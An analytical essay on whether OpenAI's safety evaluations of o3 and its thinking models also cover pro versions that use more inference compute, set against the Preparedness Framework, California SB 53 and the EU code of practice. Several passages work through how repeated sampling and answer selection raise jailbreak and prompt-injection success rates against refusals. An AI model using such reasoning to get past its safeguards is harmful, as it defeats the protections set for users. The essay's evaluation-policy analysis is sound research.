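The second is more promising. A commenter on *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), a post about a later pro model, guessed that OpenAI sees it this way. The commenter thought pro models probably add scaffolding that collects several chains of reasoning from the ordinary model and selects the best. If OpenAI has shown that the ordinary model is safe even with malicious scaffolding, then OpenAI's own scaffolding should be safe too.

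The same commenter pointed out that customers can get fairly close to a pro model by asking the ordinary model the same question many times and having a model choose the best response. At OpenAI's prices, ten o3 answers cost as much as one o3-pro answer of the same length. One early user in Mowshowitz's review said he would rather have 20 o3 prompts than o3-pro, except for some very advanced problems. Withholding o3-pro would therefore have kept relatively little from a determined attacker, since much of what it offered had been available since April to anyone willing to do some extra work.

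That is a good reply to the concern that o3-pro created a serious new danger. But it makes the April tests more important, because they would have had to measure what o3 could do with this kind of help. OpenAI's sentence about o3-pro doesn't indicate whether they did.

### Whether OpenAI skipped the tests

OpenAI published no new system card or addendum for o3-pro and instead referred readers to its *o3 and o4-mini System Card*. OpenAI's critics sometimes describe o3-pro as a model released without safety tests, but the public record doesn't establish that.

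OpenAI may have run new tests without publishing them, since the Preparedness Framework requires publication only for a "major deployment". But OpenAI had reported testing for a smaller launch in the same release notes four weeks before o3-pro. When it brought GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini to ChatGPT, it wrote that both "went through standard safety evaluations", with the results in its new online Safety Evaluations Hub. It made no such statement about o3-pro, which makes it somewhat more likely that OpenAI ran no separate tests, though it may have thought the reference to o3 was enough.

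It is also unclear whether the Safety Advisory Group considered o3-pro. OpenAI reported findings by the group for o3 and codex-1, but none for o3-pro. The group may have reviewed the release and agreed that the April findings applied, decided that the Framework didn't cover it, or never heard about it. In the first two cases, OpenAI should have an internal record of the reasoning.

Some of these possibilities are much more worrying than others. If OpenAI tested o3-pro but left out the results, the problem is transparency. If it ran no tests because the group had reviewed the matter and judged them unnecessary, outsiders might disagree, but at least someone would have considered the question. The worst case is that a product team assumed a cross-reference was enough.

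### Brundage's and Mowshowitz's objections

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI the previous year, criticised the launch in posts that Mowshowitz reproduced. He mainly objected to treating the shared model as decisive, writing that the whole point of the term "system card" is that "the model isn't the only ...". The system a user deals with also includes the model's tools, its safeguards and the amount of computing it gets, and OpenAI had changed the last of these.

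Brundage didn't insist on a full assessment. He could imagine that OpenAI had skipped one because the test results weren't very different, or because it had better uses for the time with other launches coming. If so, he thought, "they should just say that". He suspected that o3-pro was at the same Preparedness level as o3, and said he wouldn't be very concerned if models were never going to get more capable. His concern was that more launches would follow, and that lax processes, corner-cutting and groupthink become more dangerous as models improve.

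Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI could do without a new card if it explained why. He suggested three explanations it might give:

- OpenAI had tested o3 with much more computing in April, as he thought it should have, and so had effectively tested o3-pro already.
- OpenAI had tested o3-pro itself and found no important difference in the areas it tracks.
- Only subscribers paying $200 a month could use o3-pro, so it didn't count as a release. Mowshowitz didn't find this acceptable, but thought it would be consistent with some of OpenAI's earlier decisions.

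The last explanation doesn't fit the launch, because OpenAI also gave o3-pro to Team subscribers and sold it through the API on the first day. The closest precedent is deep research, which OpenAI launched for Pro subscribers, but OpenAI published a system card for it within weeks.

Mowshowitz guessed that the second explanation was roughly right. He had no inside knowledge and was making a generous assumption, one that OpenAI's wording encourages every reader to make. He still wrote, "I want o3-pro on those charts," arguing that OpenAI's safety documents consist largely of test results and that o3-pro's results were presumably different.

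Brundage would have accepted a sentence saying that OpenAI hadn't run a full assessment, but Mowshowitz wanted the scores as well. The o3-mini card shows how little work Brundage's request would have required. OpenAI explained there that outside testers and two studies of persuasion had used a slightly earlier version of the model, and that it had determined their risk recommendations "remain valid" for the final one. Readers could disagree, but they knew which results OpenAI was carrying over and that it had considered whether they still applied.

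OpenAI has continued to release pro models without their own system cards, which makes both objections seem less excessive, even though many early users found o3-pro only modestly better than o3. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* traces this practice back to at least o3-pro. The post concedes that pro models are probably just scaffolding around the ordinary ones, but argues that the combination should still count as something new because OpenAI lists it separately in the API, charges far more for it and presents it as more capable.

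OpenAI doesn't seem to have acted on the criticism in its release notes for o3-pro, where readers would look. At the end of May 2026, the notes still had the original sentence and no further explanation.

### Applying the coverage rule

The Preparedness Framework allows two different views of o3-pro. On the first, o3-pro is a setting of a model OpenAI had already assessed. Developers could already choose how much effort o3 put into an answer, and nobody would expect a separate Capabilities Report for each level. o3-pro would be one more level above the existing ones, and would need a new assessment only if the change were significant enough that the April report no longer reasonably applied.

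o3-pro runs o3 for longer, and OpenAI warned in April that this change could raise the scores. The April report might still describe a system about as strong as o3-pro if OpenAI met its own standard for demanding tests. But OpenAI can't treat the April scores as a ceiling without explaining why its warning no longer applies.

The exemption in footnote 6 doesn't help OpenAI much either. It covers models that OpenAI has distilled, fine-tuned or quantized. If o3-pro has the same weights as o3, as OpenAI's claim suggests, it is none of these and falls outside the exemption, though one could argue that an unaltered model deserves at least as much leniency as an altered one.

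On the other view, o3-pro is an updated deployment, and the test is whether it had a plausible chance of reaching a threshold. The Framework's general rule doesn't require an unexpectedly large gain, although its example about incremental updates does. That example doesn't quite fit o3-pro, whose gains were mostly small.

o3 was already close to the threshold for biology, so there seems to be a plausible chance that o3-pro crossed it. Axios (2025) reported that, the week after OpenAI released o3-pro, its executives said they expected forthcoming models to reach the High level for biological risk. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High after measuring another small improvement. o3-pro makes o3 more reliable on hard science questions, so it could bring a similar improvement. It probably didn't cross the threshold, but OpenAI's duty to test can apply even when a crossing is improbable.

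The case is much weaker in the other two categories, where o3 was further from the thresholds. Attacking a network and replicating AI research both depend on using tools over many steps, and the LiveBench result suggests that o3-pro was, if anything, worse at this than o3.

The second view therefore fits biology better. Under that view, OpenAI should have run at least its automated biology tests on o3-pro and sent the results to the Safety Advisory Group, and it may have done so. Whether it also had to publish the results depends on whether o3-pro was a major deployment, and Epoch's index supports either answer. At its release, o3-pro ranked first among the 121 models Epoch was tracking, which is hard to reconcile with a minor launch. But it had the same score as o3, so OpenAI could fairly say that it had released the same model again in a slower form.

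Cost is unlikely to have stopped OpenAI from testing o3-pro. The model can produce at most 100,000 tokens per answer, which cost $8 at the list price. Running it once on the 108 laboratory-protocol questions and the 350 virology questions from April would have cost less than $4,000 in output tokens, even if every answer had reached the limit. A thorough test would also have required applying the extra computing to the helpful-only version of o3, which takes some staff time, but OpenAI had already built that version for the April tests.

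## Whether tests of a model carry over to a version that computes longer

When OpenAI referred o3-pro readers to the o3 system card, it assumed that tests of a model also describe a version that uses more computing for each answer. It stated this assumption openly two months later in the GPT‑5 system card, and named a case where it would not rely on the assumption. How safe the assumption is depends on how the product uses the extra computing, how OpenAI ran the original tests and how close the model came to a threshold.

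### Longer reasoning, repeated attempts and voting

A product can use extra computing in several ways, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed which of them o3-pro uses.

Extra computing can let the model write a single, longer chain of thought, with more room to check its steps and abandon an approach that isn't working. No formula predicts how much this helps. On ARC Prize's easier puzzles, o3 scored 12 points higher at medium effort than at low effort. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) reports a much smaller gain for GPT‑5.5, whose heaviest thinking mode used about twice the computing of its lightest and scored less than a point higher.

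In best-of-n selection, the model answers the same question n times and a checker picks one of the answers. Suppose each attempt is right with probability p, the attempts are independent, and the checker always picks a right answer if there is one. The system then fails only if every attempt fails, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. A model that is right 20% of the time would succeed about 89% of the time with ten attempts, because 0.8^10 is about 0.11.

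In majority voting, which doesn't need a checker, the model answers several times and the system returns the most common answer. With three votes on a yes-or-no question, the system is right if at least two votes are right, which has probability p^3 + 3p^2(1 − p). Voting raises the accuracy of a model that is right 60% of the time to 64.8%, but lowers that of a model that is right 40% of the time to 35.2%, because it makes the system more likely to return whichever answer the model gives more often.

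Voting could raise a model's score on a multiple-choice biology test even on questions it usually gets wrong, because its wrong answers may be split among several options. Suppose a question has five possible answers, and the model picks the right one 40% of the time and each wrong one 15% of the time. Taking the most common of three answers, with ties broken at random, raises its chance of being right to 46%, and with enough votes it would almost always be right.

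Voting is less useful for a long laboratory protocol, since two written answers rarely match. A system could have a model compare the drafts instead, but the result would then depend on how well that model judges them.

### What an average score leaves out

These formulas use the model's chance of solving a single question, while a benchmark score is an average over many. The effect of repeated attempts can't be worked out from that average without knowing how the model's successes are spread across the questions. If o3 scored 20% on a test because it had a 20% chance on every question, ten attempts with a perfect checker would raise its score to 89%. If it always solved a fifth of the questions and never solved the rest, its score would stay at 20%.

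o3's results on software repair were somewhere in between. At high effort, it solved 69.7% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in one try, according to the launch figures for codex-1. With the same chance on every task, it would have solved more than 99.9% of them within eight tries. It actually solved 83.6%, so about a sixth of the tasks defeated it every time. More attempts of the same kind would probably have helped little with most of those.

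A model's average score can stay the same while its consistency changes. For example, a model with a 60% chance of answering correctly on half the questions in a yes-or-no test, and a 40% chance on the other half, scores 50% on average. If it instead took the majority vote of a very large number of attempts, it would always get the first half right and the second half wrong, and would still score 50%. But if a question counted only when the model answered it correctly four times in a row, its score would rise from about 8% (the average of 0.6^4 and 0.4^4) to 50%. o3-pro's science results showed a milder version of this pattern, with a three-point gain on the first try and a nine-point gain when OpenAI required four correct answers. Voting could produce this pattern, but so could other methods.

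Consistency matters for severe risks because making a weapon or attacking a network takes many steps. If a task has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 82% of the time. A four-point gain on a test of single steps could therefore mean a much larger gain on the whole task. Real tasks usually allow some recovery from mistakes, which makes the difference smaller.

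Checkers also make mistakes. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right answers but also 20% of wrong ones, and the system picks at random from the answers it accepts. For a model that is right 20% of the time, only about 53% of accepted answers are right. Ten attempts would give a success rate of roughly 52%, and a hundred would barely raise it.

An attacker's ability to check a model's answers depends on the field. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack worked, whereas a novice in biology may have no way to choose between two plausible protocols without weeks of laboratory work. Repeated attempts should therefore help more in hacking than in biology, unless the model can judge its own biology answers well. An expert could check the answers for the novice, but an attacker with access to an expert needs the model less.

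The independence assumption can also fail in the attacker's favour. Gray Swan, an outside testing firm, tried prompt injections on gpt-5-thinking, the main reasoning model in the GPT‑5 release. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *GPT-5s Are Alive* that the attacks succeeded 6% of the time on one attempt but 56.8% of the time within ten. If the ten attempts were independent, with a 6% success rate each, at least one would succeed only 46% of the time. The most likely explanation is that later attempts were better than the first, perhaps because the attackers adjusted their prompts after each failure. A model that learns from its own failed attempts could also succeed more often than the formula predicts.

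Refusals also depend on the method. o3 gave a safe response 97% of the time on the StrongReject jailbreak benchmark. If every prompt carried the same 3% risk, ten answers would include at least one unsafe answer about 26% of the time, and a selector that favored helpful answers might pick it. A majority vote among three answers would cut the risk to about 0.3%, since at least two would have to be unsafe. The 26% figure is probably too high, because failures are likely concentrated in a few prompts.

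The risk is much lower in ordinary use. OpenAI estimated in its card for GPT‑5.4 Thinking that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy. On the same assumptions, a set of ten answers would include a violation about 0.5% of the time. So it seems reasonable to carry over refusal results for ordinary requests, but a product that selects among answers needs its own jailbreak tests.

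### How much repetition o3's tests allowed

A developer can reasonably carry results over if its original tests already used about as much extra computing as the new version does. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI is supposed to test at the highest-capability settings with the best scaffolds available. In the o3 card, OpenAI wrote that it tried scaffolding, prompting and further training "where relevant", but it described its sampling in detail for only some of the tests:

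| Test | How OpenAI counted attempts | Reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | Solved within 12 attempts, based on 16 runs | Not stated |
| Simulated networks, unaided or with hints | Solved within 12 attempts, based on 30 or 16 runs | Not stated |
| Simulated networks, with part of the attack code | One attempt | Not stated |
| SWE-bench Verified | One attempt, averaged over four tries | Not stated |
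| SWE-Lancer (paid freelance software jobs) | One attempt, averaged over three runs | Not stated |
| PaperBench | One attempt | High |
| The four biology tests | Not stated | Not stated |

OpenAI averaged o3's SWE-bench results over four tries to get a steadier estimate of a single attempt, so a task that o3 solved once in four tries counted as a quarter solved. On the capture-the-flag challenges, however, one success was enough for a challenge to count as fully solved.

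That makes the capture-the-flag scoring generous. The usual way to estimate success within 12 attempts from 16 runs is to calculate how often a random 12 of the 16 would include a success. By this method, a challenge solved in only one run scores 75%, and one solved in two runs scores 95%. OpenAI wrote that it used "the best set of rollouts", which could be more generous still. The 59% that o3 scored on professional-level challenges may therefore include many challenges it solved only occasionally.

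This is good evidence about a version of o3 that makes several attempts and submits one answer, because the tests already credited o3 with its rare successes. But an attacker could also run the new version 12 times. If o3 solves a challenge 2% of the time, at least one of 12 attempts would succeed about 22% of the time. If each answer from the new version were the best of ten o3 attempts, chosen by a perfect checker, 12 answers would amount to 120 attempts, and at least one would be correct about 91% of the time. This example makes extreme assumptions, but it shows why OpenAI would need to give both versions the same number of attempts to compare them fairly.

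o3's failures on the simulated networks are more reassuring than the number of runs alone would suggest. A system with a 5% chance per run would fail 30 times in a row about a fifth of the time, yet it would almost certainly succeed within 100 runs. However, OpenAI also tracked how far the models got. On the network modelled on an online retailer, they made little progress without help, and even with a rough plan they got stuck at the step where they had to run their own code on the server. If every attempt stops at the same obstacle, further attempts are unlikely to help much. OpenAI cautioned that its milestones were only a rough measure of progress.

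OpenAI mostly measured AI self-improvement with single attempts. For SWE-bench, it explained that a real engineer has to change the code without seeing the tests used to grade the change, so extra attempts would give the model information an engineer wouldn't have. This is a sensible way to measure whether a model can do an engineer's job, but it leaves out any gain from a product that generates several fixes and picks one using tests it writes itself. That omission matters less here because o3 was far from the High threshold.

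The April scores came closest to a threshold in biology. OpenAI's description of the biology tests doesn't mention repeated attempts, voting or a reasoning setting, and the word "consensus" in it refers to the combined answers of human experts. OpenAI may have used such methods without reporting them. If it didn't, the biology results are a weaker guide than those in other categories to how a version like o3-pro would perform.

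The number of attempts a model needs to cross a threshold depends heavily on how far below it the model starts. Suppose a developer treats 64% on a yes-or-no test as a sign of High capability, and its model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly. A majority vote over three attempts is enough to reach 64%. If the threshold were 80%, it would take 17 attempts, even if they were fully independent.

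### The "strong proxies" passage in the GPT‑5 card

OpenAI launched GPT‑5 in August 2025 with a pro version, gpt-5-thinking-pro, which it described as gpt-5-thinking run with parallel test-time compute. It judged that the safety results for gpt-5-thinking were "strong proxies" for the pro version, so it didn't rerun the safety tests in the parallel setting.

OpenAI made an exception for biology, where it also tested the pro version. Its reasons were that parallel computing can raise scores on some tests and that gpt-5-thinking was near the High threshold in biology. These are close to the two conditions that the arithmetic suggests.

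OpenAI could have given the same reasons for o3-pro, since o3 was also close to the threshold in biology. This makes it hard to argue that biology tests in June would have been pointless, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI skipped them. It also suggests that OpenAI considered such tests practical, at least by August.

The June result would also have mattered more in practice. OpenAI had rated o3 below High, so a significantly higher score for o3-pro could have led to a new rating and a Safeguards Report. OpenAI was already treating GPT‑5 as High in biology as a precaution, with the required safeguards, so a somewhat higher score for its pro version was unlikely to change much.

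Mowshowitz asked why the GPT‑5 card didn't focus on the pro version, and argued that OpenAI should run its Preparedness tests only on pro, except where time is limited. This makes sense for dangerous capabilities, since if the strongest version scores low, the weaker ones usually will too. For refusals, OpenAI would still need to test the ordinary version, which far more people use. It would also need to test both on at least some questions to check whether one is a good proxy for the other.

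Testing the pro setting also wouldn't have shown everything an attacker might get GPT‑5 to do. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that OpenAI had fine-tuned its weaker open-weight models to bring out their biological ability but hadn't done the same for GPT‑5. Mowshowitz understood why OpenAI hadn't, because outsiders can't fine-tune a model whose weights are private, but he asked OpenAI to run the test before offering customers fine-tuning.

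METR's work on GPT‑5 shows how a wide margin can make up for incomplete elicitation. METR noticed that the model was still succeeding at more tasks near the end of its runs, a sign that a larger token budget might have helped. But it concluded that GPT‑5 lacked the abilities needed for catastrophic risks from autonomy "by a large margin". It estimated that the model could succeed half the time on tasks of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By Mowshowitz's account, METR would start to worry at around 40 hours. Extra computing would have to raise the estimate about 17-fold to reach that level, which seems very unlikely for a pro setting.

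### The dispute over GPT‑5.2 Pro and GPT‑5.4 Pro

OpenAI released GPT‑5.4 Thinking and GPT‑5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026 and published a system card for the Thinking version only. A LessWrong post that month, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, argued that the Pro version was probably the best model in the world for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, such as biological research. ("SOTA" means state of the art.)

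Parv Mahajan, one of the post's two authors, said they found the issue by accident. While preparing an evaluation of another company's model, they spent $6,000 running LAB-Bench, a benchmark for biology research, on GPT‑5.2 Pro when they had meant to use GPT‑5.2 Thinking. They noticed "quite a high uplift". On the benchmark's section on reading scientific figures, GPT‑5.2 Pro without tools performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with tools, at 78.3%. They looked for an OpenAI safety document to compare this with and found none that covered the Pro version.

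OpenAI adapted the laboratory-protocol questions it uses under the Preparedness Framework from LAB-Bench. But the LAB-Bench result in the post is for reading figures, which is very different from helping a novice make a weapon. The post also gives no matching score for GPT‑5.2 Thinking, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from the extra computing.

The scores it gives for GPT‑5.4 Pro have a similar limitation:

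| Test | GPT‑5.4 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 94.4% | 94.3% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 42.7% | 44.4% | 40.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 58.7% | 51.4% | 53.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 83.3% | 77.1% | 68.8% |
| BrowseComp (finding information online) | 89.3% | 85.9% | 84.0% |

These scores support the claim that GPT‑5.4 Pro was among the strongest systems available, although the companies used different tools on some tests. They don't show how far Pro was ahead of GPT‑5.4 Thinking, so they aren't enough to judge whether the Thinking results were a good proxy for Pro's.

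The title also claims more than the post establishes. Its authors found no public safety tests of GPT‑5.4 Pro but acknowledged that OpenAI might have run some internally. They said they would bet significant money that OpenAI hadn't run a set as thorough as the one in the Thinking card. They also thought it highly unlikely that the Pro version posed catastrophic risks, largely because of OpenAI's safeguards, such as its classifiers for dangerous content. Their main concerns were the precedent and the lack of data to track how fast dangerous abilities were improving. They guessed that GPT‑5.2 Pro had been the most capable model in dual-use biology (research that can help or harm) for about two months while no one outside OpenAI had the figures.

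A commenter replied that pro versions are probably the ordinary model plus scaffolding, and quoted OpenAI's sentence about o3-pro. One of the post's authors hadn't known of that sentence, and answered with the "strong proxies" passage about GPT‑5. Mahajan and his co-author then corrected the post. They accepted that pro versions were probably scaffolding, that others had raised the issue first, and that "SOTA system" might be a better term than "SOTA model".

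But they kept their recommendations, pointing to the exception for biology in the GPT‑5 card. They said outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI should have made the same exception for the later pro versions, or had done so internally. The reply about scaffolding explains why OpenAI might have considered separate cards unnecessary, but it doesn't answer either question. If the Thinking version was near a threshold, OpenAI should have tested Pro by its own reasoning from August 2025.

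The commenter suggested testing this by asking GPT‑5.4 Thinking the same question many times, having a model choose the best response, and comparing the results with those from a single answer. Outsiders couldn't reproduce OpenAI's scaffold exactly because the API hides the model's full reasoning, though they could request a summary of it with each answer. If this simple scaffold produced a large gain in biology, the published single-answer results would be a poor proxy for Pro. Hardly any gain would support OpenAI's view, but less strongly, since OpenAI's scaffold might work better.

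The post also proposed a more permanent solution, in which a team of one to three people at an existing organisation would run a standard set of tests whenever a company released a major model without a substantial system card. The set might begin with four existing tests, covering biology, virology, attacks on financial software and harmful behaviour by the model. The main obstacle was cost, which repeated sampling would increase.

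### Pro versions and reasoning effort in later cards

The next month, OpenAI was more explicit in its system card for GPT‑5.5. It wrote that it generally treats the model's safety results as strong proxies for GPT‑5.5 Pro, which uses the same underlying model with parallel test-time compute. It added that it tests the Pro version separately when it judges that the setting "could materially impact the relevant risks or appropriate safeguards posture".

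This policy is broader than the exception in the GPT‑5 card, which mentioned only biology. It also covers a setting that weakens a safeguard without making the model more capable, such as one with a selector that favours unsafe answers. Unlike OpenAI's sentence about o3-pro, the GPT‑5.5 card tells readers that most of the results describe a different setting from Pro and that OpenAI considered whether the difference mattered.

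Outside results for GPT‑5.5 give some support to the general rule. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, the Pro version scored 61.6% at its standard setting and 63.1% at its extended one, compared with about 59% to 60% for the lightest and heaviest thinking modes. Extended Pro scored four points higher than the lightest mode but took nearly seven times as long, and its margin of error overlapped with the heaviest thinking mode's. For questions like these, results for the ordinary model were a good guide to Pro, though a four-point gain in biology could still matter for a model close to a threshold.

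OpenAI began its GPT‑5.6 card by explaining that it would show how performance changes with reasoning effort. This is more useful than a single score for judging whether results carry over. If a score has levelled off at the highest effort tested, somewhat more reasoning probably wouldn't raise it much, but if it is still rising, the tests haven't reached its limit. A curve for longer reasoning can't show what happens when a product runs several attempts in parallel and chooses among them, so a pro version that works this way would still need its own tests.

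In August 2026 OpenAI also gave ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers a slider that sets how much effort, and therefore computing, an updated version of GPT‑5.6 Sol puts into a response. In the system card for that update, OpenAI treated the model as High in both biology and cybersecurity.

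## New models and substantial modifications in law and in OpenAI's 2026 governance rules

When OpenAI released the o3 variants, it could largely decide what to test and publish, because the Preparedness Framework was voluntary. Lawmakers in California and the European Union have since replaced some of that discretion with legal duties. OpenAI had released codex-1, o3-pro and ChatGPT agent by 17 July 2025, before either set of duties began. The EU duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and California's began on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Applying them to codex-1 and o3-pro is therefore hypothetical, although OpenAI has released similar variants since.

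Both sets of rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how much it used for o3. The EU threshold is 10^25 operations (individual calculations). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the older GPT-4 among the models above that threshold, so o3 was very probably above it too. California's threshold is ten times higher, so it is less certain that o3 exceeded it. The thought experiment assumes that o3 was above both.

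### California's duty to publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, created the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The Act defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer.

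Later training therefore adds to the total. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which makes the result a frontier model even though neither stage would have reached the threshold alone. codex-1's total would include all of o3's training plus its own, so if o3 was a frontier model, codex-1 was one too. The extra computing in o3-pro doesn't add to the total, because OpenAI uses it to generate answers, not for training.

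A developer must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". If the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, the report must also summarise:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results
- how far outside evaluators were involved
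- what else it did to follow its own safety framework.

A system card can serve as the report. Under the Act, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The Preparedness Framework's threshold is far higher, at thousands of casualties.

The Act doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to explain in advance, in its published framework, how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

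The Legislature listed reinforcement learning alongside "other material modifications", implying that it is one, at least for counting computing power. codex-1's reinforcement learning therefore probably made it a materially modified version of o3. It is unclear whether a "material" modification also counts as "substantial".

o3-pro is harder to place. The modifications that the Act names both involve training, which suggests that running the same weights for longer modifies nothing. But the Act defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", a phrase broad enough to include weights together with software that runs them several times and picks an answer. It also instructs courts to interpret its provisions liberally in line with its purposes, one of which is to inform the public about what frontier models can do. The narrower reading still seems more natural, since the Act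 identifies frontier models by how much computing went into training them.

The Act is clearer about what counts as a release. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. In California, a model would therefore count as deployed even if it were limited to people who pay $200 a month, one of the excuses Zvi Mowshowitz had imagined for o3-pro. If deep research was a new or substantially modified frontier model, the Act would also have barred OpenAI from offering it to Pro subscribers 23 days before publishing the system card.

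In March 2026, with the Act in force, OpenAI released GPT‑5.4 Pro without its own system card, which raised the same question as o3-pro. If Pro was a new or substantially modified frontier model, the Act required OpenAI to publish a summary of its risk assessment. OpenAI could argue that Pro was the same model using more computing power per answer, or that its assessment of GPT‑5.4 Thinking covered both. The Act doesn't clearly rule out either argument.

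From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer". It must consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered. The Act doesn't require it to propose a definition of "substantially modified".

### What the EU treats as the same model

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category that currently starts at 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out which models and companies the rules cover, but they are not binding, as the law firm Freshfields points out in *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. Developers can choose to follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote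 its chapter on safety and security.

Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its first large pre-training run, when it learns general patterns from a huge amount of data. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, anything the original developer later does to the model, including fine-tuning it for a special purpose, is part of the same lifecycle. codex-1 would therefore be the same model as o3, however much training OpenAI had added.

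A different rule applies when a company modifies another company's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company making the changes takes on a model provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. This test doesn't apply to OpenAI's changes to its own models.

An earlier draft treated some of a developer's own changes as creating a new model. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines* describes how the draft distinguished "new distinct models", each needing its own documentation and risk assessment, from "new versions", for which the developer would only update the existing documentation. The final approach avoids arguments about where one model ends and the next begins, but two generations of products that OpenAI built on one pre-training run could count as the same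 model in the EU even if OpenAI sold them as different ones. OpenAI often doesn't disclose which of its models share a pre-training run, so outsiders may not be able to tell when this happens.

In *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), lawyers complain that the final text doesn't specify what counts as a "significant change". They advise companies to consider whether their work continues an existing model or creates a new one. They had also seen institutions materially change a model's capabilities with a fairly small data set and far less than a third of the original training compute. OpenAI dropped its own compute trigger in 2025 for a similar reason.

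A variant can need testing even if it counts as the same model. In the code's glossary, a "model" can have many versions, such as versions fine-tuned for different purposes or given different tools. A developer assessing systemic risk has to consider all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones, unprotected copies of those, and any that people use widely. Under this definition, o3-pro would have belonged in the assessment of o3 because it was OpenAI's most advanced version of that model. OpenAI's claim that the two shared an underlying model would have been a reason to assess them together.

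### When an EU Model Report needs updating

A developer following the code submits a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules. The report must justify the developer's view that the model's systemic risks are acceptable, and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also describe how the developer drew out the model's abilities, and compare scores across versions and test settings. The developer includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

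Samwald and colleagues require an update when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. Their examples include serious incidents, better evaluation methods, and material changes in a model's capabilities, tendencies or access through "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute" (also called test-time compute). These last three causes correspond closely to codex-1, ChatGPT agent and o3-pro, respectively.

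A change of this kind requires an update only if it is material, and developers needn't repeat any part of an earlier assessment that remains appropriate. But if a deliberate change triggers an update, the developer must finish a full risk assessment and the updated report before it puts the changed model on the market. OpenAI therefore couldn't release a variant first and check later whether the old results still applied.

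Even without a trigger, developers must update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access haven't changed, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" for each risk they have identified.

A "similarly safe model" is the closest thing in the EU rules to a variant that inherits its parent's rating. The developer compares one version with a "safe reference model" and must explain in the Model Report how both meet the code's criteria. If they do, the developer can skip the six-monthly update and doesn't have to publish a summary of its report. Because the AI Office receives the explanation, the developer can't simply assert the resemblance, as OpenAI did in its sentence about o3-pro.

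The AI Office normally gets the full Model Report by the time a model goes on the market, and an updated report within five business days of the company approving it. The public may get much less, because developers publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The EU code could therefore have led OpenAI to test o3-pro more thoroughly without telling outsiders any more about it.

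### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the California Act and the EU code. The document is OpenAI's official safety framework under the Act and a public summary of the longer framework that the code requires. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks and includes practices that go beyond the law.

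The two frameworks can cover different releases, because the new one applies to models above the legal computing thresholds, while the Preparedness Framework applies to releases with a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous level of capability. They also cover different risks. The new framework includes harmful manipulation, a year after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, though OpenAI still prefers to address it mostly by monitoring models after release. A variant of o3 that was only more persuasive would therefore raise a risk that the new framework covers, but OpenAI might not test its persuasiveness before releasing it.

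OpenAI commits to updating a Model Report, where appropriate, if it has reason to believe that the basis for accepting a model's risks has been materially undermined. It gives three examples:

- further post-training materially changes the model's capabilities
- the model's use or integration into OpenAI's systems materially increases risk
- a serious incident occurs.

OpenAI's general test is close to the EU code's, but OpenAI left out the code's examples of additional tools and more inference compute. This probably makes little legal difference, since both lists are only illustrative. As a result, though, the code describes o3-pro's situation and OpenAI's own document does not.

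OpenAI also loosened the wording of the six-monthly review. The code requires a developer to supply an updated report unless an exception applies, while OpenAI promises to "determine whether to update" the report for its most capable models. The code's first exception applies only if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access haven't changed, whereas OpenAI exempts a model whose capabilities haven't *materially* changed. A model that had gained a browser but scored about the same on tests could therefore qualify for OpenAI's exception but not the code's. The other two exceptions are nearly the same in both documents.

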